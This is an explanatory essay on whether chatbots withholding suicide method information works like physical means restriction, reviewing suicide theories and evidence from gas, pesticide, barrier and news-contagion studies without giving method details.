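# Refusing Method Information and Preventing Suicide Through the Whole Conversation

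## Where can a chatbot interrupt the path to a suicide attempt?

About 727,000 people die by suicide each year, according to *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents* (Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues, 2026). *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* (Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates of 20 to 40 attempts for every death and, for every attempt, another one and a half to three people who have thoughts of suicide (suicidal ideation). So most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most people who attempt it survive.

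Some of these people now talk to AI chatbots. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its replies with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a conversation. Its developer then trains it further to answer some requests and decline others. Developers train chatbots to withhold method information, which is knowledge of how a suicide method works, how to obtain it or how likely it is to kill. One argument for doing so is based on means restriction, which prevents suicide by making a lethal method physically harder to reach or less lethal, and which is supported by good evidence. The argument depends on the assumption that withholding a fact works like restricting access to an object. That may be true, but a conversation can also leave a person more or less hopeful, and closer to other people or further from them, and any of this may change the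 risk too.

### A disclosure and a request

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot one evening that he has been thinking about killing himself since his marriage ended, and in the same message asks for details of a method. The first part alone would be a disclosure, meaning a message in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts without asking for method information, but the second part is a request. The chatbot replies that it will not give those details. It then thanks him for telling it and asks whether he is thinking of acting tonight and who could be with him. Because he has mentioned a sister, it suggests calling her now, and it gives him the number of a crisis line in case she does not pick up.

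Refusal means declining to answer a request or declining to engage with a message, and a chatbot can do the first without the second. In this exchange, the chatbot declined the man's request but engaged with him. It also made a crisis referral, which is a recommendation to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. If it had instead said that it could not discuss the subject and given the same phone number, it would still have withheld the method information, but it would not have engaged with him.

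A person can also ask about methods without mentioning suicidal thoughts, and may be a novelist, a worried parent, or someone who is hiding the reason for asking.

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the 0.15% into 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share has held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

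OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. Its detection system looks for something rare, and the company accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful portion of the real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would by itself produce a figure of 0.1%, two thirds of the published total. The system can also miss people who only hint at a plan, since they give no explicit indicator. And the estimate combines people who asked for method information with people who only said how they felt, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot had a request to refuse.

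Many more people use chatbots for general emotional support. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites data that up to one in eight adolescents in the United States do so. That figure covers any kind of trouble, while OpenAI's covers one week of one product and only the people who showed signs of planning or intent. Together, the figures suggest that most people who bring their distress to a chatbot are not close to choosing a method.

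### From distress to an attempt

Researchers describe a path that begins in distress and may lead to suicidal ideation. Ideation can be passive (a wish to be dead) or active (a thought of killing oneself). Some people then form an intent to act, and after that a plan. *Suicidal behaviors among refugee women in Jordan* defines a plan as settling on a specific method. An attempt is a potentially self-injurious act with at least some intent to die. Survival depends partly on the method's case fatality, which is the share of attempts by that method that end in death.

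| Stage | What refusing method information can change | What the rest of the conversation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Nothing | Whether the person finds company, practical help or treatment |
| Suicidal ideation | Little, unless details bring suicide to mind more readily | Hope, reasons for living, the sense of being a burden |
| Intent | Little | Whether the person voices doubts, and whether anyone else knows |
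| Choice of method | Whether the person learns of a method, or learns enough to settle on it | Whether someone puts distance between the person and the method |
| Attempt | Whether the person goes ahead, if no known method seems possible | Whether the person waits, or calls someone |
| Death or survival | Which method the person used, and so its case fatality | Whether help arrives |

Refusing method information is meant to help late in the path, when a person is choosing a method. The rest of the conversation can help or harm at every stage. For example, a chatbot that agrees that nothing will ever improve can weaken a person's hope. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that cuts off a conversation in a crisis effectively abandons the user, which may itself be harmful. If so, a blunt refusal could help at the choice of method but do harm at the earlier stages in the table.

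The last few rows include other people, and a chatbot has only limited ways of involving them. It can suggest that the user call someone, and the company can build a channel outside the chatbot's replies, such as the trusted contact OpenAI announced for adult users in February 2026. Such channels do not always work. ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers failed to alert parents, according to a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

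People can skip rows of the table or move back up it. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people moving towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. Bilsen (2018), in *Suicide and Youth*, a review of risk factors in young people, notes that people who think about suicide are usually ambivalent, and that a process lasting months or years often ends in a sudden, impulsive act, especially in adolescents. Among people who have attempted suicide before, the time between intention and act tends to shorten.

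This suddenness is the best argument for refusing method information. If the dangerous state is short and the person is ambivalent, not getting the information tonight might be enough to prevent an attempt. But someone who acts on impulse will probably use a method that he already knows about and has within reach. Withholding information does nothing to stop him, though the sister on the phone might be able to.

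### What creates the wish and what turns it into an act

Older theories of suicide each emphasized one cause. In *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, Klonsky and May (2015) list several, including Edwin Shneidman's unbearable psychological pain, Émile Durkheim's social isolation and Aaron Beck's hopelessness. They object that none of these theories explains suicidal thoughts separately from suicidal acts, although most people who have the thoughts never attempt suicide. Three newer theories do, and they differ in how large a role knowledge of a method could play.

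The psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory, published in 2005, attributes the wish to die to two perceptions. Thwarted belongingness is the feeling of being disconnected, with nobody to turn to. Perceived burdensomeness is the feeling that one's life is a liability to others. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory as holding that these feelings produce a passive wish to be dead, which becomes active when the person loses hope that they will ever change. To act on that wish, a person also needs acquired capability, which is a lowered fear of death and a raised tolerance of pain, built up through experiences such as abuse, combat or self-injury.

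This theory does not treat knowledge of methods as a separate factor. It holds that fear keeps people from attempting suicide, and it is not obvious that learning about a method reduces that fear, since a person can know a method exists and still be too afraid to use it.

Rory O'Connor proposed the integrated motivational-volitional model in 2011. *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour* (O'Connor and Kirtley, 2018) describes how, against a background of vulnerabilities and stressful events, a person feels defeated or humiliated, then trapped, and begins to see suicide as the way out. Belonging, reasons for living and the ability to imagine a better future make a trapped person less likely to develop suicidal thoughts, while feeling like a burden makes it more likely. Other factors, called volitional moderators, affect whether the person then acts. They are access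 to means, exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour, fearlessness about death and tolerance of pain, planning, impulsivity, mental imagery of suicide, and past attempts.

Knowledge of a method is not on that list either, but it could contribute in several ways. A detailed plan requires some of it. O'Connor and Kirtley suggest that vivid mental images work as a rehearsal for the act, and information could supply those images. They also think that exposure to suicide may make it come to mind more easily under stress. Bilsen applies the related idea of cognitive availability (how readily a method comes to mind as a possible choice) directly to detailed information about methods on the internet. On this reading, a chatbot's answer matters less because it completes a set of instructions than because it makes one option prominent.

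Only the three-step theory explicitly includes knowledge of methods. According to Klonsky and May, ideation begins when a person is in pain, usually psychological, and has lost hope that the pain will ease. It stays moderate as long as the person's connectedness to life is greater than the pain, and becomes strong when the pain is greater. A person with strong ideation makes an attempt only if they have the capacity, which has dispositional, acquired and practical parts. Practical capacity consists of concrete things that make an attempt easier, such as having both knowledge of and access to a lethal method. Klonsky and May also use this combination to explain the raised suicide rates of some medical professionals.

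Both examples combine knowledge with access. A chatbot's answer can provide only knowledge, so the theory identifies something a refusal can withhold but doesn't show how much withholding it would help.

Attachment to a chatbot might count as protective connectedness, which Klonsky and May define broadly enough to include a job, a project, an interest or anything else that keeps a person invested in living. But OpenAI, which estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, treats exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships as a warning sign. Under the interpersonal theory, a user who neglects those relationships may be losing the ties that protect against suicidal desire.

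### How well the theories hold up

The interpersonal theory is the most tested. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, pooled 122 samples and found, as the theory predicts, that low belonging combined with a strong sense of being a burden was associated with suicidal ideation. Those two factors combined with capability for suicide were associated with more past attempts. However, the effects were modest, and other combinations of the same variables predicted risk about as well. Kirshenbaum and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of adolescents, covering all three theories, and found few complete tests and mixed results. Feeling like a burden was linked to ideation more consistently than loneliness was in clinical samples, and ties to family seemed to matter more than ties to friends.

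In the newest test of the motivational-volitional model, Christiansen and colleagues gave questionnaires to 203 psychiatric outpatients in Denmark aged 13 to 19. Defeat strongly predicted entrapment (a standardised coefficient of 0.88, where 1 would mean the two rise almost exactly together), and entrapment predicted ideation less strongly (0.44). The researchers then counted how many of six volitional moderators each patient had. Each additional moderator multiplied the odds of ideation alone by 2.21 and the odds of a past attempt by 3.94, compared with patients who had neither ideation nor a past attempt. The model predicts this difference between ideation and attempts. But the study measured patients only once, so an attempt could have produced some of these traits, and it did not measure access to means. In a second Danish sample, *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model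 of suicidal behavior* finds that defeat also leads to ideation directly, with entrapment accounting for only part of the effect.

Klonsky and May tested their own three-step theory on 910 American adults recruited online. Pain and hopelessness accounted for 41% of the variation in suicidal ideation, compared with 30% for the interpersonal theory's belonging and burden. Low belonging correlated much more strongly with ideation among people high in both pain and hopelessness (0.36) than among everyone else (0.14). Tsai, Lari and colleagues, in *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of suicide in a prospective study*, followed 190 psychiatric inpatients and reported broad support for the theory. *From hopeless thoughts to suicidal attempt*, a study of adolescents, found that pain and hopelessness each led to a wish to be dead without the other, which conflicts with the theory's central claim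 that both are needed.

For the purpose of judging chatbots, there is decent support for the broad claim that loneliness, feeling like a burden, defeat and hopelessness contribute mainly to the wish to die, while other factors contribute mainly to acting on it. A conversation can plausibly affect the feelings behind the wish. There is less support for the exact combinations of factors said to produce the wish or the act.

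None of this lets anyone predict who will attempt suicide. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors (2017)* pooled 365 studies from 50 years of prediction research, and Christiansen and colleagues write that known risk factors often identify individuals little better than chance. They cite an estimate that between five and six of every hundred people whom assessment instruments class as high risk die by suicide. A chatbot with a few paragraphs of text and no medical history is unlikely to do better, so its developer cannot plan to reserve careful replies for the people who will need them.

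There is the least evidence on method knowledge itself. Klonsky and May compared 127 people who had attempted suicide with 246 who had only thought about it. The attempters scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on practical capacity. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen attempter would outscore a randomly chosen ideator about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The differences in dispositional and acquired capacity were somewhat larger, at 0.34 and 0.38 standard deviations.

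Even the small gap is hard to interpret. Anyone who has attempted suicide must have known of a method and had access to it. Practical capacity also rose with psychological pain (a correlation of 0.34) and current ideation (0.29), while the other two kinds of capacity hardly did, as one would expect if people who are suffering look for methods. Knowledge of a method would then be partly a sign of how far someone has already moved toward an attempt. Asking a chatbot for a method would be a similar sign, and worth responding to whether or not the information would have changed anything.

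Bayliss and colleagues searched for every study of what makes people capable of a suicide attempt and included 90. Fifty-five dealt with acquired capability and eight with practical factors. One of the eight examined knowledge without access. It linked exposure to suicide with ideation and attempts, but exposure is a poor measure of knowing how a method works. The reviewers say that one can only speculate about what knowledge and access contribute to the move from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. The two studies of access alone examined barriers on a bridge and rules for buying firearms, and deaths appeared to fall in both places. Any numerical case for withholding method information has to start from physical measures like these.

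## What does restricting access to the means of suicide achieve?

Means restriction usually changes something that a whole population shares, such as household gas, the pesticides farm shops sell or the railings of a bridge. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systematic reviews of such measures, which drew on 179 separate studies from 32 countries. They concluded that several kinds of restriction prevent suicides, but also found serious faults in most of the reviews.

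Twelve of the 20 reviews received a rating of critically low, the bottom grade on a standard checklist. A review got that grade if it had two or more critical weaknesses. Usually, the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance and had not listed the studies they left out, with reasons. Some of the reviews date from before 2011, when the main register for such plans opened. So the grade mostly means that a reader cannot check how the reviewers chose their studies, which calls for caution but does not make the studies wrong.

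Researchers can't randomly assign countries to have poisonous gas, so nearly all of these studies compare suicide rates before and after a change, or between places with and without it. Anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result. An interrupted time series reduces this problem by projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far later figures depart from it. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* and found that only four used this method.

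### Barriers, pesticides, painkillers and firearms

Barriers at jumping sites have the largest measured effects. One highly rated review pooled 12 studies and found a rate ratio of 0.09, which means about 9 deaths at a site after the barrier for every 100 before it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.27, so the data are reasonably compatible with a fall in deaths of between 73% and 97%.

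However, the ten reviews that cover barriers rest on just 22 studies. Steeg and colleagues put the overlap between these reviews at 35%, on a measure where anything above 15% counts as very high. The reviews largely describe the same few sites, all in rich countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The only study that reported results separately by sex found fewer suicides among men after a bridge barrier went up, but not among women.

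A fall in suicides at one site also overstates the number of lives saved if some people go to another site instead. An earlier meta-analysis, which both Steeg and colleagues and Lim and colleagues cite, found 86% fewer deaths at sites with barriers, 44% more at other sites nearby and a net fall of 28% in all suicides by jumping. These figures imply that about four in ten of the deaths avoided at the barriers were replaced by deaths elsewhere. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence pooled seven studies and found no statistically significant increase at other sites. But its central estimate was a 46% rise, and the confidence interval, which ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, is far too wide to rule out that people went to other sites.

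Some of the best evidence for barriers comes from a city in Australasia that removed them from a bridge in 1996, after 60 years. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) reports that suicides there rose immediately and substantially. A general decline in suicide might explain why deaths fall after a barrier is installed, but it can't explain this rise.

For pesticides, Lim and colleagues found that deaths fell in 19 of 23 studies. Bans worked better than rules that let only licensed users buy a product. A more recent review, which Steeg and colleagues rated highly, found that in the better studies bans cut pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. The figures for all suicides matter more because they include deaths among people who switched to another method. Pesticide control is the only kind of restriction with much evidence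 from poorer countries.

The evidence on painkillers is more disputed. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the pack sizes of certain common painkillers sold in shops. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning then fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies, but the results for deaths were mixed. Lim and colleagues calculate that suicides with the main painkiller fell by 40% in England and Wales, while suicides by other methods hardly changed. Critics cited by Sarchiapone and colleagues argue that deaths from antidepressant poisoning fell over the same years, although the limits did not cover antidepressants. If poisoning deaths were falling anyway, the limits explain only part of the decline.

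Studies of firearm laws show small effects and use weak methods. The newest review that Steeg and colleagues found covers 27 studies, 25 of them from the United States, and its reviewers warned of significant flaws in the research. Firearm suicides among young people fell in five of the six studies in an older review, but total suicides did not, perhaps because few young people in those countries used guns.

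Gun ownership has a clearer link to suicide than gun laws do. Lim and colleagues cite an American estimate that a 10% fall in ownership is associated with a 4.2% fall in firearm suicides and a 2.5% fall in all suicides. Slightly more than half of American suicides involve a gun, so the fall in firearm suicides would by itself lower the total by a little over 2%. The estimated fall in the total is at least that large, so there is no sign that people switch to other methods. But a law can barely change ownership, especially where, as Steeg and colleagues point out, many households already have several guns.

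### Domestic gas in England and Wales

For much of the twentieth century, British homes burned poisonous gas made from coal. Suicide by gas was rare in 1919, but by 1935 it accounted for 30% of suicides among men and 39% among women, according to *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011). Over the same years, the suicide rate rose from 22.1 to 28.6 per 100,000 among men and from 6.7 to 10.8 among women, and suicides by gas made up nearly all of the increase. The gas may not have caused all of it, because suicides also increased during the Great Depression, as *Suicide In England and Wales 1861-2007* (2010) points out.

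From the late 1950s the gas industry reduced the poison in the supply, and natural gas eventually replaced coal gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, studied the years from 1960 to 1971 and found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the falling toxicity. Kreitman considered whether better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could have produced such changes, and concluded that they could not. Official figures that a minister gave the UK Parliament show what happened to the number of deaths (those for 1973 are provisional):

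| Suicides in England and Wales | 1964 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, domestic gas | 1,189 | 100 |
| Men, all other methods | 1,941 | 2,150 |
| Women, domestic gas | 900 | 43 |
| Women, all other methods | 1,462 | 1,528 |
| Total | 5,492 | 3,821 |

Deaths by gas fell by 1,946 and deaths by other methods rose by 275, so the total fell by 30%. Even if all 275 extra deaths were due to method substitution, which means turning to another method when the first is unavailable, substitution would have offset only about a seventh of the fall in gas deaths.

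The official series probably misses some of the switching to other methods, because it starts in 1964. Lim and colleagues, who date the change in the gas supply from 1958, calculate that the rate of suicide by other methods rose by 28%. Kreitman also reported a general rise in other methods, and a marked one in some groups. Later accounts have tended to leave this out. Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, call Kreitman's study the most often cited example of successful restriction and describe it as showing no compensating rise, although Kreitman reports one in the study's summary.

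Women and younger men did most of the switching to other methods. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), a re-analysis of the years from 1950 to 1975, found that more of them died by drug overdose as gas deaths fell, which offset part of the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly, even though doctors prescribed the more dangerous sedatives and antidepressants to them more often than to younger men. Older men's suicides by every other method also fell. Safer gas can't explain that, so something else must also have been lowering their suicide rate.

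In several other countries, total suicides rose after the gas became safe. The starkest example is the Netherlands, where gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people between 1962 and 1973, but the overall rate rose from about 66 to 86. Suicides by other methods must have risen by about 34 per million, two and a half times the fall in gas deaths. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, that would explain less than half of the rise. Suicide was evidently becoming more common in the Netherlands for other reasons. Similarly, suicide may have been becoming less common in England for other reasons, in which case the English figures overstate the effect of the change in the gas supply.

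Lim and colleagues tried to separate substitution from such trends by comparing 29 restrictions on poisons. The median change was a fall of 1.18 deaths per 100,000 people for the restricted poison and 0.09 for all other methods. They then fitted a line relating the two changes. In their account, a slope of −1 would mean complete substitution, and they found −0.06 (confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14).

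This test is weaker than it looks, because the fitted line would have a slope well short of −1 even if substitution were complete. The line predicts the change in deaths by the restricted poison from the change in deaths by other methods. Deaths by other methods varied much more between countries than deaths by the restricted poisons did, and most of the change in them was unrelated to the restriction. The medians are better evidence, though national trends affect them too.

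Some of the gain did not last among men in England and Wales. Thomas and colleagues report that men's suicide rate rose from 12.4 to 15.2 per 100,000 between 1975 and 1992, as more of them died by car exhaust. Women's rate fell by 46% over the same period.

### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, when it was among the highest in the world, according to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, a history of the country's pesticide policy. About four in five of the people who died had taken pesticides, which many farming families kept at home. The government banned the most toxic group of products in stages between 1984 and 1995, and banned another in 1998. The number of suicides fell by 44% between 1995 and 2005.

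*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) traced the change through police records. Suicides by self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. The rate for the next most common method rose from 3 in the late 1970s to 8 in 2010–12. This rise was steepest among people aged 17 to 25, whose rate for that method roughly doubled between 1989–91 and 2010–12. Young people therefore seem to have switched methods most, although their total suicide rate also fell.

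The fall in suicides only partly matches the timing of the bans. Suicide rates among the youngest adults began to fall in the early 1980s, before most of the bans, while those of older men peaked in the mid-1990s and then more than halved within ten years. *Prospective policy analysis* describes other changes, including a presidential committee formed in 1996 and a national strategy that also covered treatment after poisoning and public attitudes to suicide. However, according to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, pesticide regulation tracked the fall in suicides more closely than employment, divorce, civil conflict or total pesticide use did.

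Hospital records show that the number of people poisoning themselves did not fall. *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* cites a rise in admissions for poisoning of all kinds, from 205 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 321 in 2007. Sri Lanka's suicide rate roughly halved over about the same period. Knipe and colleagues found that the case fatality of pesticide poisoning also halved between 2004 and 2010, in both men and women. Some of the admissions were accidents, and better transport and treatment probably saved some people. Even so, the suicide rate appears to have fallen because more people survived a crisis, rather than because fewer people reached one.

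Between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka phased out three more pesticides. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that from 2011 to 2015 pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1. This suggests almost no substitution, although suicides by other methods had been falling before the bans. The researchers therefore also compared the later rates with those predicted by the earlier trend.

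On that comparison, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than expected, but more suicides by other methods. The increase is 394 deaths in the paper's table of results and 645 in its text. Total suicides were 495 below the prediction (confidence interval 191 to 828), which fits the smaller figure better. If 394 is right, substitution offset about 40% of the fall in pesticide suicides, a much larger share than the English gas figures suggest. Most of the extra deaths by other methods were among men, though there was no clear statistical difference between the sexes.

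### How a restriction can save a life

The usual explanation is that restricting access delays an attempt, and someone who can't reach a lethal method during an acute crisis may still be alive when it passes. Sarchiapone and colleagues call this delay the "fundamental assumption" of means restriction. They describe an English bridge where suicides fell from eight a year to four after barriers went up. The number of incidents on the bridge did not fall, so people in crisis still went there, but staff reported that the barriers had given them time to step in.

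The evidence that crises are short comes mostly from people who survived an attempt. In *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, 44% of the survey participants who had attempted suicide on a road described the attempt as impulsive, opportunistic or without prior reflection. *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* found that a short interval between decision and attempt was more common than a long one. Sarchiapone and colleagues also cite research in which the risk of firearm suicide dropped steeply after the first week following a gun purchase. That would fit a short crisis, but the pattern could partly reflect people who bought a gun to kill themselves.

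Self-reports of this kind rely on people recalling their state of mind at one of the worst moments of their lives, and they may not mean the same thing by a plan as a researcher does. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* looked at 176 people who had thought about suicide, had never acted on it and said they had never made a plan. Nearly two thirds had thought of a method, and 29% of those who answered a further question had made preparations. Someone who says an attempt was unplanned may have thought through much of it beforehand.

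Interviews with survivors also have a selection problem, because they exclude everyone who died. According to *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, people who die by suicide have often thought about it for weeks, months or years, and impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal and to involve less intent to die. The interviews may therefore make crises look shorter than they were for the people who died. Data on survivors can also be incomplete. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) could establish when suicidal ideation began for only 2,274 of 2,818 people treated after an attempt in northern Japan.

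People who act suddenly may also have a long history of suicidal thoughts. Three of the seven people interviewed for the study of roads had urges on top of suicidal thoughts they had lived with for years. For someone like this, a delay of one evening ends one crisis, but another can follow, and a barrier or a ban will still be in place when it does.

It therefore matters a great deal what happens later to people who survive an attempt or are stopped. Sarchiapone and colleagues write that most people who attempt suicide do not go on to die by it. This is better supported than their claim that once help has prevented a death, the crisis will not recur. That claim is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own observation that the risk of suicide is higher after repeated or life-threatening attempts. But the people who survived or were stopped may have been less determined to die,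 so their later survival doesn't show what would have happened to the people who died.

National suicide totals can be used to check, without relying on interviews, whether restrictions only delay deaths. If they delayed them by just a few months or years, the total would climb back towards its old level. In Sri Lanka it had not done so 20 years after the 1995 ban. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995 and that this has saved 93,000 lives, mostly through pesticide regulation, even though the country could not deal comprehensively with the social and psychological causes of suicide. The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the bans, but delay alone is unlikely to explain a fall that has lasted this long.

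The explanation also rests on the assumption that many people will not switch to another method. Lim and colleagues write that people in a crisis usually prefer one particular method. Sarchiapone and colleagues' most telling evidence comes from the five counties of New York City. Suicide rates for methods that were equally accessible everywhere were similar across the counties, and the differences between counties came from methods that were easier to reach in some places than in others. If people readily switched, the counties with fewer options should have had more deaths by the methods that everyone could reach.

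"Preference" may be too strong a word for some of these choices. People who had survived an overdose said they chose it because the drugs were already in the house. A method may attract people because it is close by, because it seems less frightening or shameful than others, or because it comes to mind easily. Restricting access can work in any of these cases, provided that the next method is harder to reach or accept.

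How many people switch to another method depends on which others are available. In Taiwan, Lin and Lu found that suicides by swallowing poisons, mostly pesticides, fell by about 70% in men and 74% in women between 1983 and 1993. Suicides by other methods did not rise overall, though they may have risen among men aged 25 to 44. The government had restricted pesticides, but the farming population was also shrinking, so fewer people had pesticides at hand anyway. Medicines and domestic gas were easy to obtain, and Lin and Lu suggest that people did not turn to them because they were not yet common methods of suicide in Taiwan. Lin and Lu also found that, in earlier studies from Western countries, young people and men were the most likely to switch.

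Restricting a method can still save lives when people switch to another, if the substitute has a lower case fatality. This probably happened often in Sri Lanka, where people continued to poison themselves but with less lethal products. A switch to a more lethal substitute can have the opposite effect. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined data on 79,780 hospital patients. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18% and their case fatality fell by 67%. Bans on pesticides of low toxicity did not reduce self-poisoning, and case fatality rose after them.

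### What the successful measures changed

Partial restrictions did worse. When Japan made car exhaust less toxic but still dangerous, suicides by that method doubled as car ownership grew. Australia required cleaner exhausts only in new cars, and the rate there was 36% higher ten years later. By contrast, changing the domestic gas supply gave every household on it the safer product. Pesticide bans likewise removed a product for everyone, while licensing left it available to those who qualified.

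The measures that succeeded protected people without anyone having to identify who was at risk, including people who had told nobody about their thoughts and people who had never seen a doctor. Lethal means counselling, in which a clinician talks with a person at risk or their family about putting distance between the person and a lethal method, also reduces physical access, but only one household at a time and only after someone has noticed the danger.

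These measures changed the pesticides farmers kept and the gas supplied to homes, and did not depend on keeping anyone ignorant. Sri Lankan farmers still knew after the bans that pesticides can kill, and British families in 1973 still knew that people had died by gas.

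## Does withholding information about a method work like removing the method?

Defenders of refusal usually state the means restriction argument in a sentence or two. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now. Whiteside said that reducing access to a person's preferred method is one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide, and that chatbots "must block that path, every time". She said that in a crisis, attention narrows until suicide looks like the only way to stop the pain, and details about methods feel urgent. People in this state, she added, do not realise that they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

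In *Online harms?*, a study of suicides among young people in the United Kingdom, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) suggest that regulating online information about methods could prevent suicides. They cite as evidence the success of barriers, pesticide controls and limits on painkillers.

All of that evidence concerns objects. To carry it over to information, one also has to assume that:

- the person does not already know enough to act;
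- they cannot easily learn it somewhere else while the crisis lasts;
- the information would make an attempt more likely, or more likely to kill;
- without it they will wait or use something less lethal, and will not turn to a method they already know.

Whiteside did not defend these assumptions in the interview. In addition to refusal, she wants chatbots to connect users with other people, and to connect a user in acute crisis to a crisis line.

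### How readily a method comes to mind

Cognitive availability is the idea that best connects objects with information. Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, distinguish it from physical access and argue that prevention can limit both. They discuss it mainly in relation to the media, which can supply technical information about a method and can also portray suicide sensationally or inaccurately. They conclude that limiting both kinds of access can work where people are unlikely to switch to another method, and in combination with psychological and social help.

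In *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide*, Jones, Quayle and colleagues (2024) use "cognitive availability" to cover both how readily a method comes to mind and what a person knows and believes about it, such as how painful it is and how it works. They note that nobody has yet developed a validated measure of the concept.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a particular method has already thought of it, so refusing to answer can't keep it out of mind, though it can withhold knowledge of how the method works. The chatbot can also avoid bringing up methods that the person has not mentioned. Evidence that news coverage makes a method more prominent therefore only partly supports refusing a direct question.

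### A method that spread through the news

In November 1998, Hong Kong newspapers reported a woman's suicide in detail. According to Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, it was the first publicised suicide by that method, which had been very rare. Within five years it was the second most common method in both Hong Kong and Taiwan. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) traced its spread through death records from eight Asian countries and territories, five of which had complete data:

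| | Year the rise began | Share of suicides, 1995 or 1996 | Share of suicides, 2011 | Extra deaths by this method up to 2011 | Total suicide rate during the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1999 | 0.4% | 13.4% | 2,506 | Rose |
| Singapore | 2000 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 163 | No linked change |
| Taiwan | 2001 | 0.6% | 24.1% | 11,306 | Rose |
| Japan | 2003 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 32,636 | Rose among women only |
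| South Korea | 2008 | 0.7% | 7.0% | 3,127 | No linked change |

The order in which the method spread fits the movement of news better than changes in physical supply. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the materials had become much easier to obtain, and in Japan and South Korea one of the main products had become scarcer. Hong Kong and Taiwan share a written language, so people in one could read the other's reports. Japan and South Korea, which have different languages, followed some years later, after heavy coverage of cases there.

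The extra deaths by this method in the table total nearly 50,000, but some of these people would otherwise have died by another method. About two thirds of the deaths were in Japan, where more than four fifths of those who used the method were men. Among Japanese men, suicides by other methods fell as the new one spread, which suggests substitution. The Japanese figures for 2008 to 2010 also include some deaths by a different method.

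Taiwan provides better evidence that a new method added deaths. There were 2,075 more suicides in 2006–08 than in 2002–04, according to figures in *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* (Lin, Chang and Lu, 2010). The new method accounted for 1,801 of the increase, and deaths by the most common older method also rose. If people had only been switching methods, deaths by the older methods should have fallen. *Suicide Methods in Asia* adds that people who used the new method differed from those who used other methods, and that some might not otherwise have died by suicide.

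However, suicide in Taiwan had been rising since 1992, and Thomas and colleagues found no change in the overall trend when the new method appeared. The rise in suicides by other methods had levelled off in 1997, two years before the new method appeared. The new method may have kept total suicides rising when they would otherwise have levelled off. Alternatively, the earlier rise may have continued, with people switching to the new method. Thomas and colleagues think this substitution is the less likely explanation because of the two-year gap, but they can't rule it out.

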